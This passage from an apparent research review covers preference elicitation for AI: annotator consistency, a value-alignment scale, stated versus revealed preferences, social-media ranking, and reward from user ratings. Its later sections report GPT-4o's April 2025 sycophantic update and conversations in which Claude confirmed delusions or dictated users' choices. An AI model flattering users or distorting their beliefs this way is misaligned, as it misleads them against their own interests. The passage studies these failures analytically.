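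| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The last two rows show different problems. Many people changed their ratings of the app request, but the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so a developer could deal with this by averaging over more annotators. Ratings of the reactor request fell by 15 points on average, and one person rated the two versions 100 and 0. Adding annotators there would only give a more precise estimate of the effect of the wording.

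This assumes that the reactor prompts are equivalent, as one researcher judged them to be. One version mentions ignoring alarms, while the other presents the goal as maximising power output. Some participants may have thought the second request was less reckless.

In the other four pairs, the researchers expected one prompt to seem worse, for example because it asked for a more graphic account of animal cruelty. In 7.9% of cases, participants rated the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher.

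Across all seven pairs of prompts, 11.6% of the comparisons were strongly inconsistent. The paper also reports a rate of 35.7%, but that counts every gap of 15 points or more, including gaps in the expected direction. The lower figure is a better guide, though it still depends on only seven pairs. In a follow-up survey with two reworded pairs, two of the 15 participants (13%) were inconsistent.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

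Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100.

Their appendix suggests smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

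To test the verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure may come from adding the two, which gives 28 prompts (18.7%), but neither filter alone changed that many verdicts.

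Some verdicts would change no matter which annotators the researchers removed, especially in a dataset with so many borderline prompts. Recomputing the verdicts from a random half of the annotators would show how many changes to expect by chance.

There is a bigger problem with how the filter defines inconsistency. PluriHarms has no repeated answers, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm:

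inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within a theme / expected variance of equally many of their ratings picked at random

A ratio well below 1 means that an annotator rates the prompts on a theme similarly, even though those prompts can range from mild to severe. Suppose one annotator gives every prompt about self-harm a 90, while another gives a question about warning signs a 5 and a request for methods a 95. The second annotator gets the higher inconsistency ratio despite paying closer attention to the differences between prompts.

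This could also explain why people with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings on average (a correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgements. But people who judge each request on its details may find more requests acceptable. In that case, the filter would remove these people's point of view and make the training data stricter without making it more reliable.

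Li and colleagues treat disagreement in the same ratings as useful information. They found that education, politics and experience of online toxicity helped predict how harmful people considered the prompts, although personal traits alone explained only 2.3% of the variation. Safety models also predicted the ratings better when adapted to individual raters. This improvement would not occur if people answered purely at random, though some of it may come from learning who rates harshly.

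Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so their filter probably would not disproportionately remove any one social group. It could still remove people who share an unusual view. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Where judgements are stable

Ghafouri and colleagues concede that their criticism applies less where one answer is clearly better. Agreement was higher on "much better" pairs in the memory study, which is weak evidence that they are right.

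People can also answer consistently when the question is well defined. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators re-rated some pairs of answers after a delay, with the order reversed. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. However, they appear to have rated how similar the answers were, which leaves less room for personal taste than asking which answer they preferred.

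Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a better statistical model, such as one that estimates each annotator's reliability, can help developers handle unreliable answers, but they argue that different problems need different remedies. Developers should rewrite a confusing question, for example, while no model can recover a preference that an annotator never had.

To detect these problems, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, ideally in a later session. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also recommend letting annotators answer "unsure".

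They consider 15 to 20 repeated items enough to estimate one person's consistency, which seems optimistic. Someone who chose at random would match their earlier answer on about 10 of 20 pairs, while someone who favored one option in each pair three to one would match on 12 or 13. Chance could easily produce that difference. The repeats would be more useful if combined across annotators to check a whole dataset or find the kinds of prompt that produce unstable answers.

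### A new scale for perceived value alignment

Researchers can also improve the questions. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a 13-item questionnaire about whether an AI system seems to share a user's values, goals and preferences. Eight items cover value understanding, with statements such as the system "can put itself in my shoes". Five cover value manifestation, or whether the system's actions reflect what matters to the user. Agreeing with one of these five, that the system "led me away from what I wanted", lowers the score.

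Hegemann and colleagues started with 1,429 items from earlier questionnaires and removed those that were redundant, irrelevant or hard to generalise. Seven experts rated the remaining 274 for relevance, which left 106. Participants then used these items to judge one of six scenarios, including a household robot and a travel-planning chatbot. From 518 usable responses, the researchers found two groups of items, and participants tended to give similar answers to items in the same group.

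The two-part structure also fitted a new sample of 259 people well. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items in a group agree, was 0.91 for manifestation and 0.89 for understanding. A six-item version gave nearly the same overall scores, with a correlation of 0.96.

Hegemann and colleagues tested whether the scale responds to good and bad behaviour by showing some people a self-driving car that turned carefully and others one that took a risk. In another comparison, a chatbot planned a budget trip either to London, England, as the user intended, or to London, Ontario. Manifestation scores were 0.81 standard deviations higher for the careful car and 0.96 higher for the correct trip. The differences in understanding were smaller, at 0.24 and 0.45.

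These comparisons don't separate misaligned values from poor performance. A chatbot that sends someone to the wrong London has made a mistake, whatever its apparent values. Manifestation scores also correlated at 0.67 with ratings of the system's reliability and competence, so the scale may partly measure whether the system did its job.

The wording of the items may also have influenced the two-part structure. All eight understanding items are favourable to the system, and the five remaining manifestation items are all unfavourable. The researchers dropped the only favourable manifestation item because it fitted poorly with the others. If some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, that alone could make favourable and unfavourable items separate into two groups.

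Hegemann and colleagues did not retest participants because they expect perceived alignment to change from one interaction to the next. Showing the same people the same video again would still have tested the scale's reliability. All participants were in the United States or Britain, and they watched or read about interactions instead of using the systems.

Even a perfectly reliable version would only measure how aligned a system seems. A user might feel understood by a chatbot that flatters them but gives poor advice. Hegemann and colleagues propose studying whether developers could train a reward model to predict people's answers to the six-item version. They warn that a system trained with such a model may learn to appear understanding, and recommend pairing the scale with behavioural measures that don't depend on the user's impression.

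## Two experiments that compare what people say with what they choose

A measure that doesn't depend on users' impressions of a system has to come from what people do, and the simplest thing to observe is a choice between two options. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* used PRISM to roughly compare the priorities people stated with the attributes they rewarded, but the replies in PRISM differed in many ways at once. Two experiments from 2026 fixed the options in advance, so the researchers knew how each pair differed. In both, people's choices predicted other choices better than their words did, by about four percentage points.

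### When people want help with an email

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) examines when an AI system should offer to draft an email without being asked. The researchers asked 50 people who handle email at work to imagine being a project manager at a large technology company. Each participant read 15 pairs of situations (750 comparisons in total), chose the one in each pair where they would rather have AI help, and gave a reason.

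GPT-5 wrote the 16 situations, one for each combination of four factors:

- urgency, such as a call starting in an hour or a request with no deadline
- effort, such as a full quarterly report or a one-line confirmation
- the sender's importance, such as a director or a colleague on another team
- the type of request, routine or new

Afterwards, participants ranked the four factors by importance. Urgency came first, with an average rank of 2.06, and effort second, with 2.18.

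Their choices showed a different pattern. Lai and colleagues scored each situation using the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to turn annotators' choices into rewards, and then correlated the scores with each factor. The correlation was 0.597 for effort, 0.244 each for the sender's importance and the type of request, and roughly zero for urgency.

To see what problems the mismatch would cause a developer, the researchers compared three simple rules for predicting which situation a participant would choose. Each rule adds up the factors using fixed weights.

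| Source of the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Self-reports | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

The self-report rule scored 1.2 points lower than the equal-weights baseline but beat the other baseline, which always predicts the more common answer and scored 55.2%. Lai and colleagues' conclusion that self-reports did worse than "naive baselines" is therefore true of only one of the two. The 3.6-point gap between self-reports and choices is 27 of the 750 comparisons.

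### Problems with the email comparison

The gap may partly reflect how Lai and colleagues built the rules. Participants ranked urgency and effort almost equally, but the self-report rule gives urgency a third more weight. The choice rule has an advantage because its weights come from correlations in the same 750 comparisons it predicts. The researchers also tested four machine-learning models on comparisons the models had not seen. The best scored 60.5%, still significantly above the self-report rule, so the advantage of choices is probably real but small.

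All the rules also use one set of weights for everyone, so they test whether the average ranking describes the average choice, not whether individuals know what they want.

A more serious problem is that the ranking question asked how important each factor was "in terms of an email worth drafting" and did not mention AI. Someone could sensibly think that urgent emails most deserve a reply and that long ones most deserve AI help. Both answers would then be accurate, and the apparent contradiction would come from how the person understood the question.

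The reasons people gave while choosing support this reading. Urgency was the most common single theme, at 20.3% of reasons. But 14.7% were about a task being complex and 12.8% about it being too simple to need AI, so reasons related to effort were more common overall. In the written answers at the end of the study, 66% of participants mentioned urgency and 32% mentioned effort. Lai and colleagues suggest that stressful deadlines are easier to remember and that needing help with a deadline sounds more professional than avoiding hard work. Either could be right, but the final question was again about emails "worth drafting", so the change in wording could explain some of the shift.

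The finding that urgency doesn't matter is also less certain than the finding that effort does. Each correlation is based on only 16 situations, so an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5. The details of particular situations could also have hidden an effect. For example, one of the urgent emails asked only for a copy of a slide deck, which leaves an AI system almost nothing to draft.

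Finally, the participants made their choices by answering questions about imaginary situations, and no one wrote an email or received a draft. The study therefore compares two survey formats, one that asks people to rank factors in the abstract and one that asks them to choose between concrete cases. Its evidence favours concrete cases, but it cannot show that people's behaviour at work contradicts what they say.

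### Instructing an AI agent to choose between lotteries

Participants in the second experiment had money at stake. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, recruited adults in the United States through Prolific and had them make 13 choices, each between two lotteries. One choice was between $2 for certain and a 50% chance of $5. The screen also showed each lottery's average payment and how much its payments varied.

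Participants then wrote instructions (a prompt) for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They had to stay on the writing screen for at least a minute and could look back at their earlier choices. Next, they decided whether an agent should receive the prompt or the record of their choices. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agents.

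For each participant, Ellis and Huang gave the prompt to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 and the record of choices to another. Each copy predicted the 13 new choices, and its accuracy was the share it got right. This is a held-out prediction test like the one on PRISM.

Everyone received $5 for taking part, plus the proceeds of one lottery played for real. A random draw determined whether that lottery came from the participant's own new choices, from the agent with the prompt, from the agent with the record, or from whichever agent the participant had picked. A careless prompt could therefore cost the participant money, though usually only a few dollars.

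Across the 147 people who completed the experiment, the agent with the choices was right 75% of the time and the agent with the prompt 71%. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the agent with the prompt gained more than four-fifths as much over guessing as the agent with the choices. Over 13 questions, the four-point difference is about half a question per person.

### Why the prompts fell short

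People might write accurate prompts and then change their minds, or the agent might misread the prompts. To test these explanations, Ellis and Huang used each prompt to predict the choices its author had made before writing it. The predictions matched only 69.4% of those choices, about the same as for the later ones. Participants could refer to their earlier choices while writing, so a change of mind cannot be the main problem.

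The researchers also had Claude write a description of each person's preferences from the 13 earlier choices. An agent given only this description got 74% of the later choices right, compared with 71% for an agent given the person's own prompt and 75% for one given the raw choices. A written description can evidently convey most of the information in the choices, but the participants left some of it out of their prompts.

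The result depends partly on which model writes the descriptions. Descriptions written by GPT-5.4 were no better than people's own prompts, but when GPT-5.4 read descriptions written by Claude, they again worked better than the prompts. A developer who wants to summarise people's choices in words therefore has to check the summaries as well.

### What a few choices can reveal

A short record of choices can be informative in this task because people seem to differ mainly in how much they dislike risk. A standard economic model captures this with a single number, *ρ*:

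expected utility of a lottery = sum of (probability of each prize × usefulness of that prize)

usefulness of *x* dollars = *x*^(1 − *ρ*) / (1 − *ρ*)

When *ρ* is 0, only the average payment matters. As *ρ* rises, extra dollars count for less and a sure payment becomes more attractive. Ellis and Huang estimated *ρ* from each person's 13 choices, along with a second number for how consistently the person chose. The fitted model predicted 76% of the new choices, about as many as Claude did from the same record.

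Two choices can narrow down *ρ* considerably. Suppose someone chooses $2 for certain over a 50% chance of $4, but chooses a 50% chance of $5 over the certain $2. The first choice suggests *ρ* is above 0, and the second suggests it is below about 0.25. A prompt such as "I prefer to play it safe" doesn't show where that person would start to gamble.

An agent learns much less from easy choices. In one pair, the first lottery offered a 60% chance of $3 and otherwise $1, and the second offered a 70% chance of $4 and otherwise $2. The second is better for both cautious and adventurous people, so choosing it doesn't distinguish between them.

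A few choices would probably not be enough to capture preferences with more dimensions. What someone wants from AI replies involves length, tone, accuracy and much else, and can change with the request. In PRISM, even about 20 ratings from a person hardly improved predictions for that person.

### People whose choices follow the Allais pattern

Some people's choices do not fit any value of *ρ*. The best-known cases are named after the economist Maurice Allais. Two of the pairs in the experiment illustrate one such pattern:

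- $3 for certain, or an 80% chance of $4
- a 25% chance of $3, or a 20% chance of $4

Many people in experiments of this kind take the sure $3 in the first pair and the chance of $4 in the second. Each choice seems reasonable alone, but expected utility theory rules out making both, however much or little the person dislikes risk. The second pair is the same as the first with every chance of winning cut to a quarter, so someone who prefers a certain $3 to an 80% chance of $4 should also prefer a 25% chance of $3 to a 20% chance of $4.

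Ellis and Huang counted how many of four possible reversals like this, in either direction, each person showed. The two agents did about equally well for the 24% of people who showed none. Each additional reversal came with a drop of 2.2 points for the agent with the choices and 4.4 points for the agent with the prompt, which implies a gap of nearly 10 points at four reversals.

This is probably because such people need a more complicated prompt. "Take the safer option" matches the first choice above but not the second. An accurate prompt would say to take a guaranteed payment when there is one, and otherwise to choose the larger prize if the chances are similar. Few people would think to write that, especially if they have not noticed the pattern, but the record of their choices already includes the exception.

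Inattention could also produce reversals. Someone choosing at random would show two of the four reversals on average. But random choices alone would not widen the gap, because a random chooser's record is no more useful than their prompt. People who rush may also write poor prompts, so some of the widening could come from low effort rather than the Allais pattern.

The number of people who show the pattern also depends on the lotteries. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reviewed 81 experiments in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* and called a closely related pattern fragile, as it was more likely to appear with large imaginary payments than with small real ones. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) reports that the pattern in the example above also varies with the design. The 76% of participants who showed at least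 one reversal should therefore not be read as a fixed share of the population.

### Picking the wrong agent

Many participants misjudged which agent would serve them better. 59% chose the agent that used their record, and the rest chose the one that used their prompt. Of all participants, 35% chose the agent that predicted fewer of their choices.

That figure exaggerates the error, because an agent counted as the worse one even if it trailed by only one question in 13, which no one could have foreseen. People's average beliefs are better evidence. Those who chose the prompt expected it to beat the record by 7.3 percentage points, but it did 4.1 points worse. Those who chose the record were right that it would do better but overestimated its advantage.

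Most people (85%) chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. When they explained their decision, 77% mentioned the AI agent's ability but only 50% mentioned their own ability to communicate. They may have assumed that a capable agent would understand their prompt, and not considered what the prompt left out. If so, users who decide how to convey their preferences will not reliably choose the better method.

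### Choices as the test of choices

Both experiments score each method by how well it predicts more choices, which favours choice data. In the lottery experiment, the new questions were also very similar to the old ones. Two repeated old questions with every prize multiplied by ten, and several others changed the amounts or probabilities slightly. An agent with the record could often find a nearly identical earlier question and repeat the answer, while an agent with the prompt had to apply a general instruction.

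A fairer test would also include decisions unlike those in the record. A written statement that someone can't afford to lose money this month would help an agent choose an insurance policy or a phone contract, but a list of that person's lottery choices might not. Ellis and Huang did not test such decisions, so their result applies to an agent that has to repeat familiar ones.

For that job, predicting the next choice is a reasonable goal, and the experiments suggest how to elicit preferences for it. Survey designers can show people concrete pairs instead of asking them to rank abstract factors, and ask for reasons while the case is in front of them. They can also include hard cases, where people are likely to differ, and leave out those where nearly everyone agrees.

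The results do not justify replacing surveys with records of behaviour. In both experiments, researchers designed the choices to be informative and participants considered them one at a time. Everyday data from social media feeds and chatbots lack those advantages. Many questions about AI also do not correspond to any choice an individual makes. For example, someone's lottery choices or use of a chatbot will not show whether they want AI systems to help decide court cases.

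### Which answer people would stand by

A method can predict people's choices well by reproducing their mistakes. If someone clicks on the worse lottery in an easy pair, an agent following the instruction "get me the most money" is marked wrong for picking the better one. We therefore can't determine what people intended from how often a method matches their choices.

The problem arises when the prompt and the record point to different choices, as they did on 25% of questions. Ellis and Huang also tested an agent that had both. When the two conflicted, the Claude agent followed the prompt 66% of the time, even though the record was the better predictor. They count this as a loss of accuracy but acknowledge that prioritizing explicit instructions may be desirable for safety. It is also what the user wants if they would stand by the prompt over the record.

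In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked participants which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, including the rule that the Allais pattern breaks. About 85% wanted a given rule to determine their choices. The researchers then showed participants where their own choices had broken a rule they wanted to follow. In 47% of cases participants changed their choices to fit the rule, in 13% they gave up the rule, and in just over a third they left the conflict in place.

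Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had made sensible rules look more attractive by presenting them alongside absurd ones, so they removed the absurd rules. They also displayed the lotteries so that participants could see what they might regret, and let everyone revise their decisions, including people who had not wanted the rules. Among the violations they could classify clearly, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

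The studies used different lotteries and covered somewhat different rules, so their figures are not directly comparable. But in both, some people corrected their choices and others kept them, so when a user's instruction and behaviour conflict, a developer can't assume which one is the error. An AI agent could point out the conflict, for example that the user asked for safe options but twice took the gamble, and ask which to follow. Neither Lai and colleagues nor Ellis and Huang gave their participants that opportunity.

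## Social media feeds and ChatGPT's rating buttons: inferring intent from behaviour

Outside experiments, people's choices aren't set up to be informative, so companies have to interpret whatever their users happen to do. Social media companies were doing this at scale years before ChatGPT. They rank posts by predicting how each user will react. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

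Behaviour is an appealing source of data because every visit leaves a record. Surveys produce orders of magnitude less data, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) point out in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a platform that learns only from behaviour to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or hopes that someone will take the bowl away.

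### A user with two minds

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two decision-makers. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. The considered self thinks about the whole visit, and the model counts only its benefit as good for the user. A visit works like this:

- Each item gives the considered self an average value of *v* but costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
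- After each item, the considered self still wants more with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items bring it no value but still cost *W*.
- With probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The paper calls *p* "moreishness".

The part of the visit that the considered self wants lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and the unwanted part that follows lasts *p*/(1 − *p*). This gives two formulas:

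average length of a visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The table applies them to an invented platform, with *W* set to 1.

| Content | *v* | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds people's interest for longer | 2 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Takes longer to deliver less | 1.5 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
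| Harder to stop watching | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |

All three changes lengthen the average visit from five items to eight, so a platform that measures only length would consider them equally successful, even though one raises the user's benefit by 60% and another cuts it by 60%. The padded content lowers the benefit without involving the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough.

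If the platform keeps making its content harder to stop watching, visits reach ten items when *p* is 5/6, and the net benefit falls to zero. Beyond that point, the considered self expects to lose by visiting and stays away, so use rises steadily and then collapses. When content differs only in moreishness, the version that maximises use always leaves the user with no net benefit.

Content that is hard to put down can also be more enjoyable, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose that *v* in the starting row rises by 0.8 as *p* goes from 0 to 1. The net benefit then rises from 5 to 6 when *p* is 0.5 and falls back to 5 when *p* is 0.75, so maximising use helps this user up to a point.

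Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out which situation a platform is in. The platform could ask people how long they had wanted to stay and compare the answer with how long they stayed. This would show a gap in the last row of the table, where users wanted five items and watched eight. It would not detect padded content, because users who saw padded content meant to watch all eight items. Detecting padding requires asking whether the visit was worthwhile.

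The model is theoretical and includes no estimates of *p*, *q* or *v* for any real platform. It also assumes that users know roughly how much they will overstay, and that the considered self is always right about what is good for them. But someone who plans to read in the evening and watches videos instead may have needed the rest.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking system with what people said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users in the United States installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their personalised timeline. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. This newest-first timeline reflects whom people followed but not Twitter's ranking.

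Participants saw the two sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they reported which emotions it expressed, which emotions it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered it political, they also answered questions about its leaning and hostility. The table shows how the personalised timeline differed from the newest-first one, in standard deviations.

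| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

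The researchers had registered these comparisons in advance, and the results were similar when GPT-4 labelled the content of the tweets. Milli and colleagues conclude that the ranking does not cater to users' stated preferences. That is fair for political tweets, but across all tweets people slightly preferred the personalised timeline. This preference was surprisingly small, given that Twitter had found in its own experiments that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

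The same form asked how angry, sad or anxious each tweet made the reader, which could have made people more reluctant to say they wanted upsetting tweets. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national election survey. Although the newest-first timeline removes the direct effect of ranking, past recommendations may have influenced whom people followed.

### Ranking tweets by survey answers

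Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline based on the survey. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets from the roughly 20 each person had judged, breaking ties at random.

This timeline contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking, and its tweets made readers happier. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the timelines.

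Whether this side effect counts as a failure depends on what the ranking is for. If the aim is to show people what they say they want, the timeline worked, and people wanted less criticism of their own side. If the aim includes exposing people to opposing views, the survey is a poor guide because it asked only about individual tweets, and someone who wants a politically balanced feed might still say no to most of the opposing tweets that come up.

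The researchers reduced the problem by changing how they ordered tweets with the same score, putting those without political hostility first. The resulting timeline had far fewer hostile tweets and did not increase exposure to the reader's own side. Ties must have been common, because 20 tweets shared only three possible scores, so the rule could affect much of the order. It adds a goal chosen by the researchers, but only where the user's answers don't determine which tweet comes first.

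The simulation drew on a limited pool of 20 tweets. Twitter had included about half of them because it predicted engagement, and civil tweets from political opponents may have been rare among them. Nobody actually used the new timeline, so the experiment can't show whether people would have liked it or kept coming back to it.

### A survey question that predicts return visits

Before platforms will rank content by survey answers, they need to know whether people will keep coming back. In 2024, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues reported in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that several platforms had found a link between predicted survey answers and long-term use. The link depended on the survey's wording and on how the platform measured use, and the researchers knew of no clear public evidence for it.

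*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), published by Meta, surveyed people in 18 countries immediately after a recommended video appeared in their feed. It collected about 64,000 responses on how likely people were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just been shown. In separate surveys, other users said whether the video had been worth their time or how well it matched their interests.

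The researchers then predicted whether each person would come back the next day and watch more than a minimal number of videos. Their baseline model used 28 days of past activity, that day's activity, and likes, comments and shares. The table shows how often the predictions were right with and without a survey answer. "Low-signal" users are those with little recorded activity.

| Information in the model | All users | Low-signal users |
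|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus likelihood of returning for similar posts | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Plus whether the video was worth their time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus match with interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

One answer about one video improved a model by five percentage points, even though the model already used a month of behavioural data. This is good evidence that a survey can supply information that behavioural records lack. But the wording mattered a lot, since the other two questions added nothing detectable.

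The question that worked asked people to predict whether they would return, and the test measured whether they did. People can expect to return without wanting to. Someone who regrets their viewing habits could honestly answer "very likely" and be back the next day. Of the three questions, the one about whether the video was worth the person's time comes closest to measuring what people would want on reflection, but it did not help predict return visits. Either the answers were too noisy or people often return to a platform for reasons other than finding it worthwhile.

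In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, users decide deliberately whether to start a visit, so return visits would be better evidence of benefit than long ones. Real users may also open an app out of habit, in which case return visits are open to the same objection as time spent.

### Filling in the missing answers

A platform cannot survey every user about every video, so Bakhshi and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the missing answers. They counted "likely" and "very likely" as positive and the two "unlikely" options as negative, and left out neutral answers because including them made the predictions worse. The model estimates the probability of a positive answer from features of the user, the video and how the user interacts with similar content.

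The researchers then used the predictions to adjust Meta's existing ranking. Videos with a predicted probability above 0.76 moved up, those below 0.38 moved down, and those in between stayed where they were. They set the upper threshold so that about 80% of the videos above it would have received a positive answer. For the lower threshold, they aimed to be right only 60% of the time, so about 40% of the videos moved down would have received a positive answer.

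They tested the change for 14 days in an A/B test, in which some users get a new version and others keep the old one. Visits per user rose by 0.03%, likes by 0.17%, and skipped videos fell by 0.19%. Negative reactions changed more, with "not interested" responses down 2.6% and reported content down 1.4%. (The paper calls these percentage points, but that unit makes no sense for visits per user, so they are probably relative changes.)

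The drop in complaints suggests that the new ranking removed some videos that people disliked. The effect on visits was tiny, with a margin of error almost as large as the effect. All the reported outcomes are behavioural, so they do not show whether people found their time on the platform more worthwhile.

Predicting missing answers also carries over non-response bias, the error that arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Suppose half of a platform's users are heavy users, of whom 10% answer, and half are light users, of whom 2% answer. If 70% of heavy users and 40% of light users would return for a video, the true figure is 55%. The raw answers show 65% because heavy users give five of every six answers.

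Bakhshi and colleagues dealt with this by estimating how likely different kinds of people were to respond, based on characteristics such as age, region and activity, and giving more weight to answers from the kinds of people who rarely did. In the example, this would bring the figure back to 55%.

Weighting works only if people who answer the survey would give similar answers to comparable people who don't. If the light users who skipped the survey would have said yes only 20% of the time, the true figure would be about 45%, but the weighted result would still be 55%. The researchers checked that the weighted respondents matched the wider group on recorded characteristics, but this check can't detect differences in opinion. The training formula they give for the predictive model counts every answer equally, so it is unclear whether the weights affected the ranking.

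For users who never answer surveys, the system predicts answers from those of respondents with similar behavioural records. If one person enjoys watching political arguments and another watches them compulsively, their records may look the same, in which case the system will predict the same answers for both.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbots collect a more direct signal through buttons that let users rate a reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Clicking one takes less effort than answering a survey, but few people do it. *Reading Between the Lines*, a 2025 study of a chat tool for software developers, found that users rated about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), and that only 2% of conversations included a rating. Non-response bias could therefore be severe, though users may rate a general chatbot's replies more or less often.

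OpenAI used these ratings to train an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT.

The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company's early assessment was that several changes, including the new signal, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

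An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If predicted thumbs-ups make up 10% of the total score, the frank reply wins by 0.76 to 0.63. At 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.64. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though the frank reply still scores higher on the main signal.

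OpenAI's account did not include the real weights or separate tests of each change, so how much the thumbs data contributed to the sycophancy is unknown. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, which the company said can worsen sycophancy in some cases.

Before launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, although none specifically measured sycophancy, and users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the model and later called this the wrong decision.

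The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage and internal signals, including feedback from users, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

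User feedback therefore helped cause the problem and reveal it. A rating records whether one reply pleased one person at that moment. Users could object to the model's constant agreement only after they had noticed it across more than one reply.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed user discussions about ChatGPT's sycophancy and found serious concern in 9.5% of them and positive feelings in 10.0%. One user said the model's validation had improved her mental health, while another blamed it for unfounded confidence in a failing project. People who post about a chatbot's personality are unlikely to be typical users, but their posts show that the same behaviour can suit one person's intent and go against another's.

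### Whether approval tracks users' interests

The Anthropic study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched a much larger set of conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, for ones that could disempower users. Such conversations could distort users' beliefs about reality, replace their value judgements with Claude's, or lead them to act against their own values. Examples include Claude confirming a user's belief that they were under surveillance, declaring someone's partner a narcissist, and writing messages to a love interest word for word.

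Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% (about one in 1,300) of 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025. To study approval, the researchers had a language model classify each interaction in a separate sample of over 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, for all three kinds of disempowerment. The pattern held across subject areas, so it is not explained only by people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

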